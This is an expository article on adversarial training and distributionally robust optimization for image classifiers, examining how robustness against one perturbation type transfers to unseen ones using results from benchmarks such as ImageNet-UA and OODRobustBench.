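# Narrow transfer of robustness training to unseen perturbation types

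## What is robustness training, and when is a perturbation unseen?

Robustness training is a family of methods that prepare a machine-learning model for disturbances to its input. The developer chooses a kind of disturbance, such as a small change to every pixel of an image, and trains the model on the most harmful examples of it. Adversarial training, the best-known method, does this one input at a time, while distributionally robust optimization does it for whole distributions of data. Both can help a great deal against the disturbances the developer chose, but the protection often extends poorly to others.

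*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared two image classifiers for CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training against pixel changes so small that a person would hardly notice them. The researchers rotated each test photograph by up to 30 degrees either way, trying 31 angles, and counted it as correct only if the classifier got it right at every angle. The ordinary classifier was correct at every angle for 24.71% of the photographs, and the adversarially trained one for 20.98%. Training against pixel changes did not help the classifier recognise rotated objects, though a person can still recognise them easily.

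### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training data, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM). With θ for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss, the goal is:

```
min over θ of  E[ L(θ, x, y) ]
```

Here E is the average over training examples. Adversarial training adds a step inside the average. For each input the developer specifies a perturbation set S(x), also called a threat model, which contains every change δ that the model should withstand. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the objective in the form that most later work uses:

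```
min over θ of  E[ max over δ in S(x) of  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

The inner maximum is an attack that finds the allowed change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that change. If the loss ends up small for every δ in S(x), no allowed change can fool the model on that input, but this guarantee does not cover changes outside S(x).

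For a large network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, because the loss rises and falls irregularly as the pixels change. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). (The search climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to the loss with its sign reversed.) On CIFAR10 they let each pixel value move by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the procedure runs as follows:

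1. Start at a random point inside the allowed range. A pixel value of 100 begins somewhere between 92 and 108.
2. Hold the model fixed and compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring back any value that has left the range. A value that steps from 107 to 109 returns to 108. This is the projection.
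5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been seven moves, then update the model's parameters on the resulting image, with its original label.

Each PGD step computes x′ = Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and Π is the projection. The weight update relies on Danskin's theorem, which shows that the gradient with respect to the weights, taken at the true inner maximum, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the worst-case loss falls steadily during training.

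Their CIFAR10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share it still classified correctly after the worst change found for each image, was 45.8% against a 20-step version of the attack. This is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss harmful changes. To check how much PGD was missing, the researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended in many different places but with very similar loss values, which suggests that much worse changes within the set are at least hard to find by following gradients.

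### The size of a change

A perturbation set is defined by a type and a maximum size. The size of a pixel change is usually measured with an ℓp norm. Suppose an image has three pixel values, and they change by 3, 4 and 0. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 4. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(9 + 16) = 5. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes, 7.

Researchers often rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 levels out of 255 becomes 8/255, or about 0.03. This is a small change to any one value, but the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so all of them can change at once. A CIFAR10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If every value changes by 8 levels, the ℓ∞ norm is 8, the ℓ2 norm is about 443 and the ℓ1 norm is 24,576. If only one value changes, by 100 levels, all three norms are 100. This second change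 far exceeds an ℓ∞ limit of 8, but it is much smaller than the first in the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms.

A set defined by one norm does not necessarily contain a set defined by another, and their size limits are not directly comparable. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests models with limits of 75 for ℓ1, 2 for ℓ2 and 4/255 for ℓ∞, all standard choices in robustness benchmarks, but these numbers alone are not enough to rank the three by difficulty. Norms are also a poor way to measure rotations. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a small rotation looks harmless to a person but can be a large change in an ℓp norm because it changes so many pixels.

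### From single inputs to whole distributions

Sometimes the trouble lies in the mix of data and not in any one input. A classifier that learned to recognize waterbirds from photographs taken mostly over water may later meet many more of them on land. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is a distribution shift. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) prepares for it by minimizing the worst average loss over a set 𝒬 of data distributions, the uncertainty set:

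```
min over θ of  sup over Q in 𝒬 of  E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ]
```

E_Q is the average when the data follow distribution Q, and sup means the largest value or, if there is no largest, the limit that the values approach. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how a newsvendor should order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. His uncertainty set held every distribution with that mean and variance. In machine learning the choice of uncertainty set is less obvious. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe the set as the possible test distributions on which the model should perform well. They warn that a very broad set can produce an overly pessimistic model, fitted to worst cases that would never occur.

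Adversarial training is a special case of DRO in which the uncertainty set contains every distribution that can be made by moving each training point a distance of at most r. The worst distribution in this set moves each point to wherever its loss is highest within that distance, so the highest average loss over the set equals the average of the points' highest losses. Kuhn and colleagues prove this equality under mild conditions. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, express the same limit as a penalty on the attacker, which is zero for moves up to r and infinite for longer ones.

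The transfer problem arises because the training objective, in adversarial training and in DRO generally, does not include loss outside the chosen set, even just past its boundary. Two models can therefore reach the same value on the objective and behave quite differently outside the set. Any protection a model has there is a by-product of how it learned to resist the perturbations inside.

### Four ways of being unseen

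A new attack can use the same type of perturbation as the training did. Mądry and colleagues also attacked their CIFAR10 network by running PGD on a different loss function, and accuracy was 46.8%, close to the 45.8% under the original attack. Both attacks searched the same set, with the same ℓ∞ limit of 8, so the result shows that the training was not tied to one search method. It does not show whether the network resists perturbations outside that set. A perturbation can lie outside the set in four quite different ways.

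An unseen perturbation may be of the trained type but larger. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply once changes went slightly beyond that limit. Similarly, according to *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), a model's advantage under a distribution shift of one strength may not hold under a slightly stronger shift of the same kind. Failure stops being informative when the perturbation is large enough. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 on the same scale can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier could be expected to identify the original.

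The type of perturbation may itself be new, as rotation was in the opening case. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test for new types with elastic warping, simulated fog and snow, and several other distortions. They call an attack unforeseen if the designer of the defence did not know about it and a human would judge the true label unchanged. The second condition is needed because a change that turns a 3 into an 8 should change the answer.

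Unseen combinations are easier to overlook. A developer might train against pixel changes and rotations, using whichever does more harm to each image, and reasonably conclude that the model has seen both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, consider an attacker who mixes the two types, using a fraction β of the limit on one and the remaining 1 − β on the other. They prove that mixing gives the attacker no advantage if both types are ℓp changes and the classifier is linear. For ℓ∞ changes mixed with rotations and translations, they prove in a simple statistical setting that the mixture is stronger than choosing the more harmful of the two, even against a linear classifier. The total limit is no larger, so the extra damage comes from the mixing. Engstrom and colleagues added pixel changes on top of rotations and translations, without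 dividing a shared limit between them, and found that the losses in accuracy roughly add up.

Natural changes in the data are the hardest to define, because photographs from a new source differ from the training photographs in many ways at once. No one has specified a set of allowed changes, and no attacker picks the worst of them, so the obvious measure is plain accuracy on the new data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that training methods that worked against synthetic perturbations gave little or no consistent improvement on shifts in real data. Success on the other three kinds of unseen perturbation is therefore weak evidence of robustness to natural changes.

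### What to compare a model with

Transfer is a gain in robustness to an unseen perturbation, measured against a baseline. Two baselines are in common use, and they can give opposite impressions of the same model.

Kang and colleagues trained classifiers on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs and tested them on six unforeseen types of attack, each at six sizes. To score a model on one type, they added up its accuracies over the six sizes, divided by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against that attack could achieve, and multiplied by 100. A score near 100 therefore means that the model does about as well as models trained against that attack, not that it classifies nearly all the images correctly.

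An ordinary classifier averaged 14.0 on the unforeseen attacks, while one trained against ℓ∞ changes of size 8 averaged 42.2. The training transferred well by this comparison, since it tripled the score. But the trained classifier scored 82.6 on ℓ∞ attacks, so it lost about half its robustness when the attack changed. Kang and colleagues stress this second comparison and conclude that current defences provide "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". That fairly describes how exposed the model remains, but it leaves out the substantial improvement over no robustness training.

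The ordinary classifier scored 7.3 on ℓ∞ attacks, so the training added about 75 points on the trained type and 28 on the unforeseen types. A little over a third of the gain carried over, but this ratio is too rough to rely on heavily because it compares one attack with an average of six others.

Transfer can also be negative, which only the untrained baseline can reveal. The fuller results of Engstrom and colleagues include translations of up to 3 pixels and cover the handwritten digits of MNIST as well:

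| Dataset and training | Unmodified images | Worst translation | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 92.62% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ adversarial | 80.21% | 59.02% | 20.98% | 6.02% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ adversarial | 98.65% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |

On MNIST, training against ℓ∞ pixel changes cut accuracy under the worst translation from about 90% to 34%, while accuracy under rotation barely changed. On CIFAR10, the trained model did worse on translations and rotations separately and slightly better on the two combined, though its 6% accuracy there is too low to be useful protection. In this table, ℓ∞ training does not consistently help or hurt spatial robustness.

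The first column shows that adversarial training also lowered the CIFAR10 classifier's accuracy on unmodified photographs by 12 points, and any photograph misclassified when upright counts as a failure on the rotation test. Of the photographs each classifier got right when upright, the ordinary one still got 27% right under the worst rotation and the adversarially trained one 26%. By this measure, the training made almost no difference to resistance to rotation, and nearly all of the deficit in the opening case comes from the general loss of accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* recommends controlling for baseline accuracy when studying natural shifts, and the same advice applies here.

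These comparisons are unreliable if the attack is weak. When Engstrom and colleagues used gradients to search for harmful rotations and translations, the ordinary CIFAR10 classifier appeared to keep 62.69% accuracy. An exhaustive search over a grid of angles and shifts reduced it to 2.80%. Gradient search works well for pixel changes but gets stuck on rotations, so a researcher who used it for both could mistake a failed search for robustness. The size of the perturbation can also mislead. Kang and colleagues show a model trained on ℓ2 changes that seems to resist mild elastic warping but loses that resistance when the warping is strong.

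### The biological question

Biologists also have terms for how living things keep working under disturbance. Stabilizing selection favours an intermediate value of a trait and removes deviations from it. *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* (Rünneburger and Le Rouzic, 2016) models this in simulated gene networks, with fitness falling along a bell curve with distance from an optimum. Canalization is a trait's evolved insensitivity to environmental or genetic disturbance. *The phenotypic variance gradient* describes a test for each kind. The environmental test measures how much the trait varies among individuals of the same genotype raised in different environments, and the genetic test measures how much it varies among individuals of different genotypes raised in the same environment. Cryptic genetic variation consists of inherited differences with no visible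 effect in usual conditions. These differences can accumulate because selection does not remove what has no effect, and *Competition's Role in Shaping Cryptic Genetic Variation* notes that novel or stressful environments in particular can reveal them.

If hidden differences surface in unfamiliar conditions, the buffering that hid them must have limits. The question for biology is whether selection buffers a trait only against variation the population has met. A common reading is that past selection sets the limits, much as a perturbation set limits what adversarial training covers. But *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* attributes canalization to the structure of developmental networks as well as to stabilizing selection, and buffering that comes from structure might well extend to conditions no ancestor experienced.

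## How much robustness do image classifiers keep against perturbations they were not trained on?

Adversarially trained image classifiers usually keep some robustness against unseen perturbations, but much less than against the perturbations they were trained on. The amount varies greatly with the type of perturbation, and for some types the training makes the classifier less robust. Researchers have measured this since 2019 with growing collections of attacks and models. Their results can seem to conflict, often because they used attacks of different strengths or compared the trained model with different baselines.

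### Thirty-two attacks on one architecture

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, used ResNet-50, a standard image network, and full-size photographs from 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Three of their five attack types limited the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm of the pixel change. A JPEG attack changed the numbers that the JPEG format stores in place of pixels, and limited how much any one number could change. An elastic attack moved pixels to nearby positions, with a limit on how far each could move and a smoothing step that made neighbouring pixels move together.

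Each type came in six or seven sizes, each double the one before, for 32 attacks in all. The ℓ∞ limits ran from 1 to 32 levels out of 255, and the elastic limits from 0.25 to 16. The researchers trained models against each type at a range of limits and tested every model against all 32 attacks. They used more search steps in testing than in training (50 rather than 10 for most types, and 100 rather than 30 for elastic distortions), so that a model would not look robust only because the search was weak. Each attack searched for a perturbation that would make the model give one particular wrong answer, picked at random. This is harder than causing just any error, so the accuracies are probably higher than they would be under the untargeted attacks most other studies use.

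The clearest failure of transfer came from training on elastic distortions. Training with a limit of 4 or more generally raised accuracy against elastic distortions of size 4 or more and lowered it against every other attack. Some of that drop may reflect a general loss of accuracy, as did most of the deficit on rotated photographs in Engstrom and colleagues' work. Even so, training this model to resist strong warping would have made it more vulnerable to small pixel changes.

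Testing a model at only one attack size can easily give a misleading estimate of how well its robustness transfers. Almost any model will resist an elastic attack of size 0.25, because the picture barely changes, so a tester who tries only that size on a model trained on ℓ∞ changes may conclude that the training transfers very well to warping. At size 16 almost any model may fail, and the same training will seem not to transfer at all. Only the sizes in between can distinguish a model that gained protection from one that did not.

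Kang and colleagues set the smallest size for each perturbation type so that a model trained against the attack would be about as accurate as a model trained on unmodified images. They set the largest size so that the attack would either greatly reduce accuracy, even for models trained against it, or distort the images enough to confuse people. To show the effect of poorly chosen ranges, they cut these ranges so that the types no longer matched in strength, which made the ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger than in the full results.

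Even with matched ranges, doubling an ℓ∞ limit may strengthen the attack more than doubling an elastic limit does. The researchers therefore drew only conclusions that would hold however each attack's strength grew with its size. The finding that elastic training does harm meets this standard, because the harm appeared across the other perturbation types and sizes and did not depend on comparing one particular elastic attack with one particular ℓ∞ attack.

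In the same grid, models trained on ℓ2 changes were slightly less accurate than ℓ∞-trained models against ℓ∞ attacks, but more accurate against all the others. Geometry may explain part of this. A 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 colour values, so moving every value by 12 levels gives an ℓ2 norm of about 4,660, which is within the study's largest ℓ2 limit of 4,800. That limit therefore allows every ℓ∞ change of up to 12 levels, along with many larger changes confined to fewer pixels. An ℓ∞ attack of size 8 is a different type of perturbation, but it falls within the set used for ℓ2 training at that limit, so it is not really unseen.

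### Eight attacks absent from training

Kang and colleagues also expanded their test of unforeseen adversaries. The 2023 version, with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author, is called ImageNet-UA and uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its main score comes from eight attacks, and a developer may not train on any of them:

- Wood overlays a pattern of rings like wood grain.
- Glitch turns the image grey, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar.
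- JPEG changes the image in its compressed form.
- Gabor covers parts of it with a striped noise pattern.
- Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons.
- Pixel makes the image blocky.
- Elastic warps it.
- Snow adds snowflakes.

Each attack has adjustable settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes. The attacker uses PGD, a gradient search, to find the most damaging settings within a fixed limit. In one comparison, trying 1,000 random settings per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search reduced it to 7.2%.

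The score, called UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks, each at a medium size:

```
UA2 = (1/8) × [ accuracy under Wood + accuracy under Glitch + ... + accuracy under Snow ]
```

Unlike the 2019 score, UA2 does not adjust for the difficulty of each attack, so a low score can mean either that protection did not transfer or that the attack is very hard to resist. Human raters could still identify 91.2% of the attacked images, compared with 95.4% of the unmodified ones. Glitch was the hardest attack for them, at 80.2%.

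The table gives results for three ResNet-50 models and for DINOv2, a larger model trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training. The ℓ∞ training limited perturbations to 8/255 and the ℓ2 training limited them to 5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Test | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 86.1% |
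| ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | 0.0% | 38.9% | 34.1% | 15.3% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 42.6% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 17.7% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 46.2% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 17.2% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 29.9% |
| UA2 (mean of the eight unseen attacks) | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 27.7% |

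Training on ℓ∞ perturbations raised UA2 from 1.6% to 10.0%. Accuracy rose against all eight attacks, but unevenly, by nearly 18 points against Wood and by less than one point against Kaleidoscope and Gabor. Accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack itself rose by 38.9 points, so the average gain against the unseen attacks was a little over a fifth as large. Repeated runs from different random starting points changed UA2 by only about a tenth of a point, far less than the differences between these models.

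Kang and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline because the ℓ2 model averaged 13.9% across the eight attacks. Its lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack, where it scored 39.7% and the ℓ∞ model scored 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ∞ model averages 10.4% and the ℓ2 model 10.2%. The two models could have scored about the same on a different set of eight attacks, so the table is weak evidence that ℓ2 training protects more broadly.

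Both kinds of training lowered accuracy on unmodified images by about 20 points. Milder training reduced accuracy less but also gave less protection. With a limit of 1 for ℓ2 or 2/255 for ℓ∞, accuracy on unmodified images was 69.1% and UA2 was 6.4% in both cases. The drop in accuracy was also smaller for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. With ordinary training, it scored 83.8% on unmodified images and 9.7% on UA2, and a version of similar size trained on ℓ∞ changes scored 76.1% and 22.3%. The two ConvNeXt models may differ in other parts of their training, so adversarial training may not account for all of the gain in UA2. *VanillaBench* (2026), which covers 186 adversarially trained models, reports an average accuracy loss on unmodified images of 3.5 to 17.5 points compared with ordinarily trained models of the same architecture, depending on the dataset and perturbation set.

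#### Random distortions

The loss of ordinary accuracy matters because most image distortions in everyday use do not come from an attacker. Adversarial training helped against simulated snow designed by an attacker to cause errors, but it lowered accuracy when Kang and colleagues applied snow and their other distortions with random settings. The ordinary ResNet-50 got 55.2% of these randomly distorted images right, compared with 40.6% for the ℓ∞-trained model and 43.2% for the ℓ2-trained model.

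Most of this reversal comes from the adversarially trained models' lower accuracy on unmodified images. Under the random distortions, the three models kept 73%, 74% and 77% of their accuracy on unmodified images, so adversarial training did not make them more sensitive to these distortions. But the ordinary model would still be the better choice for a user who wants the most correct answers.

Adversarial training helps more against random changes when they resemble the changes used in training. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on seven datasets and measured how often each gave the right answer after small random changes to the input. Adversarial training generally improved this figure, in most cases by more than methods designed to improve it. The random changes stayed within a norm limit around each input, the same kind of set that adversarial training searches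 for worst cases. Changes that add snowflakes or wood grain fall outside that set. Training for random changes gave weaker protection against worst-case changes than adversarial training did.

#### How robust is DINOv2?

DINOv2 has the highest UA2 score in the table, but that alone doesn't show that large-scale pretraining protects better than adversarial training. DINOv2 appeared to keep 15.3% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, which is surprising for a model without adversarial training. Kang and colleagues checked this result with a stronger search built from parts of AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. It reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 0.0%, even with perturbations half as large. The same search lowered the accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

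PGD had therefore missed many harmful changes to DINOv2 but found most of those for the ResNet-50. The eight unseen attacks also search with PGD, so DINOv2's 27.7% is an upper limit on its true score, which could be much lower.

Other models that learned without labels are similarly sensitive to the choice of attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tested eight models on ImageNet. Seven had learned without labels, including DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and one had learned from labels. The eight models kept between 26% and 43% accuracy under one setting of PGD, and between 0.1% and 1.2% under another.

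### Hundreds of models and two kinds of shift

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 706 models to test whether better protection against the training attack generally brings better protection against other perturbations, which a study of a few networks cannot show. Most of the models fall into three groups: 396 trained on CIFAR10 against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, 239 trained on CIFAR10 against ℓ2 changes of 0.5, and 56 trained on ImageNet against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. Some models came from public collections, and the researchers trained the rest. The figures below are from the final version, published in 2024, except where noted.

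The benchmark separates two ways a test can differ from training. One is a threat shift, where the test images come from the same source as the training images but the attack is new. The benchmark includes six such attacks. One keeps the training norm but allows larger perturbations, and another uses a different norm. ReColor changes the image's colours, and StAdv warps the image by shifting pixels. PPGD and LPA can change any pixels as long as the image stays close to the original on LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two pictures look to a person.

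In a dataset shift, the attack is the same as in training but the images are new. For CIFAR10, these include two new collections of similar photographs, a set of downsized ImageNet pictures, and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. ImageNet has four alternative collections. The benchmark also adds 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five levels of severity. The attacker then perturbs the shifted images within the usual limit. This tests whether protection against a known attack holds on different images, so it is stricter than measuring plain accuracy on them.

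The table shows the average drop in robust accuracy, in percentage points, from its level against the training attack on the usual images. The last two columns are projections of the best possible result, explained below.

| Training | Drop under dataset shift | Drop under threat shift | Projected ceiling, dataset shift | Projected ceiling, threat shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 18 | 18 | 66% | 52% |
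| CIFAR10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 42 | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 27 | 22 | 43% | 52% |

The drop varies widely between dataset shifts. For CIFAR10 models trained on ℓ∞ changes, it averaged 18 points, but it was 30 in fog and 38 on the artistic renditions.

Some of the fall in robust accuracy under dataset shift occurs because the new images are harder to classify even without an attack. When the dataset shifted, the accuracy of the most robust ℓ∞ model for CIFAR10 fell from 93.2% to 76.0% on unattacked images and from 70.7% to 44.4% under attack. The model therefore kept about 76% of its unattacked accuracy when attacked on the usual images but only 58% on the new ones, which shows that its protection against attack had also weakened.

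Much of the 42-point drop for ℓ2 models, which seems to contradict the two earlier studies, probably comes from the sizes of the attacks. The different-norm test for these models is an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, which on a CIFAR10 image can have an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, roughly three and a half times the training limit of 0.5. These models also have higher accuracy on the attack they were trained on, because an ℓ2 change of 0.5 is easier to resist than an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, so their accuracy can drop by more. The best ℓ2 model averaged 36.7% over its six unseen attacks, and the best ℓ∞ model averaged 35.8% over its own six. The two sets of attacks differ, but these figures give little reason to think that ℓ2 training transfers much worse.

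#### Robustness lost and robustness gained

These drops compare an unseen attack with the training attack, so they do not measure transfer. Li and colleagues report results for a model that is close to a baseline without robustness training. This model, CARD-Deck, was built to withstand ordinary corruptions rather than attacks. It classified 96.5% of unmodified CIFAR10 images correctly, but 0.0% under the unseen attacks. A small network with standard ℓ∞ training averaged 27.9% accuracy on the same attacks and 49.4% on the attack it was trained on.

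Nearly all of that 27.9% is a gain over the baseline, though the architectures differ. The network averaged 45.5% on the two unseen ℓp attacks, which used a different limit or norm, but only 19.1% on the four others, which used warping, recolouring or changes limited by their visual effect.

#### The fitted lines

With hundreds of models, Li and colleagues could plot robustness against the training attack on one axis and robustness against a shift on the other, and fit a straight line:

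```
unseen robustness = slope × seen robustness + intercept
```

In the first version of the paper, each extra point of robustness to the training attack on CIFAR10 was associated with about 0.66 points of robustness to other ℓp attacks and about 0.37 points to non-ℓp attacks. Because robustness to unseen attacks rises more slowly than robustness to the training attack, the gap between them widens as models improve. This explains why, in the final version, the most robust models lose the most under a shift. The top ℓ∞ model for CIFAR10 scored 70.7% on the training attack and 35.8% on the unseen ones, while the lowest-ranked model in the paper's main comparison scored 43.3% and 24.8%. The top model lost more but was still 11 points ahead on the unseen attacks.

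A slope is not very informative if the points lie far from the line. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. It was above 0.9 for most dataset shifts and above 0.7 for unseen ℓp attacks. For LPA and StAdv, it was close to zero among the CIFAR10 models trained on ℓ∞ changes, so the ℓ∞ robustness of these models does not help predict their robustness to warping. Robustness to ReColor, however, followed ℓp robustness closely. The single slope of 0.37 for all non-ℓp attacks therefore combines attacks against which robustness improves along with ℓp robustness and others against which it hardly changes.

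The projected ceilings in the table come from extending the lines to a model with 100% robustness against its training attack. Such a model, trained on ℓ∞ changes to CIFAR10 images, would still reach only 52% on the unseen attacks. For some shifts the gain is very small. In fog on ImageNet, for example, ten more points of robustness against the training attack add only about one point. The ceilings depend on present trends continuing far beyond any existing model, since the best ℓ∞ model for CIFAR10 reaches about 71%. They are also less reliable for threat shifts, where some of the lines fit badly. They are best read as estimates of what more of the same training would achieve, and a new method could exceed them.

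Some existing methods lie well above the line. Two models with the same architecture scored almost the same on the training attack, 53.5% and 53.8%. The first, which had standard adversarial training, averaged 27.9% on the unseen attacks, while the second, which used a modified method called hypersphere embedding, averaged 46.2%. The second model rose from 70th place to third in the overall ranking on shifted tests.

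One model did surprisingly badly, losing 46 points of robustness when the researchers added Gaussian noise to the images, while the average loss was 9. Three other models trained by the same published method had no such drop, so something specific to that one training run probably caused it.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Newer evaluations confirm that protection is uneven between perturbation types, and they show more clearly how much a ranking can depend on the size of the attack.

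*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) includes four classifiers that each trained on a single non-ℓp attack and then faced twelve attacks. The table shows a selection of the results for standard training, without the extra term that the paper proposes:

| Trained on | Unmodified images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColor | Snow | Elastic | Mean of the 11 unseen attacks |
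|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | 87.1% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 56.2% | 5.7% | 57.8% | 76.0% | 32.2% |
| ReColor | 93.6% | 7.0% | 37.2% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| Snow | 95.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 14.4% |
| Elastic | 94.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 53.7% | 79.5% | 24.8% |

Training on snow gave 92.0% accuracy against snow and almost none against ℓ∞, ℓ2 or StAdv attacks. Robustness transferred unevenly between Elastic and StAdv, which both warp the image. Training on StAdv gave 76.0% accuracy against Elastic, but training on Elastic gave only 7.5% against StAdv. The StAdv model was more accurate against Elastic than against StAdv itself, which suggests that Elastic was the milder attack at the sizes tested. If so, robustness transfers more easily from the harder attack to the easier one.

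These figures show how much accuracy remained, not how much the training added, since an ordinary classifier would also retain accuracy under some of the milder attacks. Where accuracy was near zero, however, the training left practically no protection. Each of the four classifiers withstood all twelve attacks on at most 0.05% of images.

The 2019 warning about attack size applies equally to current leaderboards. RobustBench, the best-known public ranking of robust models, tests each model at one fixed attack size. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) instead search for the smallest change that makes a model misclassify each image. Robust accuracy at a given size is then the share of images that need a larger change to be misclassified, so one set of searches gives a curve over all sizes.

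The curves of different models often cross. When Scionis and colleagues tested perturbation sizes other than RobustBench's standard one, 17 CIFAR10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking. A larger perturbation of the trained type is the mildest kind of unseen perturbation, but it was enough to reorder the best models.

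This is compatible with the close link that Li and colleagues found between robustness at different sizes. Across hundreds of models of very different quality, a model that is much better at one size will nearly always be better at another. But models near the top of a leaderboard are only a few points apart, so small differences in how fast their accuracy falls can change their order.

Purification defences clean an image before classifying it. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) compares several of them on CIFAR10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and other data, using ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. One of them, ADBM, uses a cleaning model tuned on ℓ∞ changes. On CIFAR10, it kept 49.6% accuracy against the ℓ1 attack and 63.3% against the ℓ2 attack, compared with 44.3% and 60.8% for DiffPure, an earlier purification method. If the tuning accounts for the difference, it raised accuracy by a few percentage points on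 norms it did not include.

Those scores are harder to trust than the ones for adversarial training. Li and colleagues left most such defences out of their benchmark because many use randomness or run an optimization loop at test time, which can make a standard attack fail where one designed for the defence might succeed. A high score against an unseen norm could therefore mean that the attack missed perturbations that would fool the classifier, as happened with DINOv2's ℓ∞ score.

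## Why does protection against one perturbation fail to cover another?

Adversarial training makes a model rely on features of the input that the training attack cannot easily change, but another attack may be able to change those features. Researchers can prove this for simple models, and it accounts for some of the narrow transfer in real image classifiers. The rest comes from perturbations that the training never included, and from models that learn to resist only one method of searching for perturbations.

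### Each norm penalizes different weights

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. For an input x with correct label y, the margin is y(w·x + b), where w is the list of weights. A positive margin means a correct answer. If an attacker may change the input by at most ε in some norm, the lowest margin the attacker can reach is:

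```
worst margin  =  y(w·x + b)  −  ε × ‖w‖*
```

Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines as the most that a change of size 1 can move the score. It depends on the norm that limits the attacker. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) derives the most harmful change in each case:

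| Limit on the change | Most harmful change | Loss of margin |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Move every input value by ε, in the direction that hurts | ε × sum of the absolute weights |
| ℓ2 | Move each value in proportion to its weight | ε × Euclidean length of the weights |
| ℓ1 | Put the whole change on the value with the largest weight | ε × largest absolute weight |

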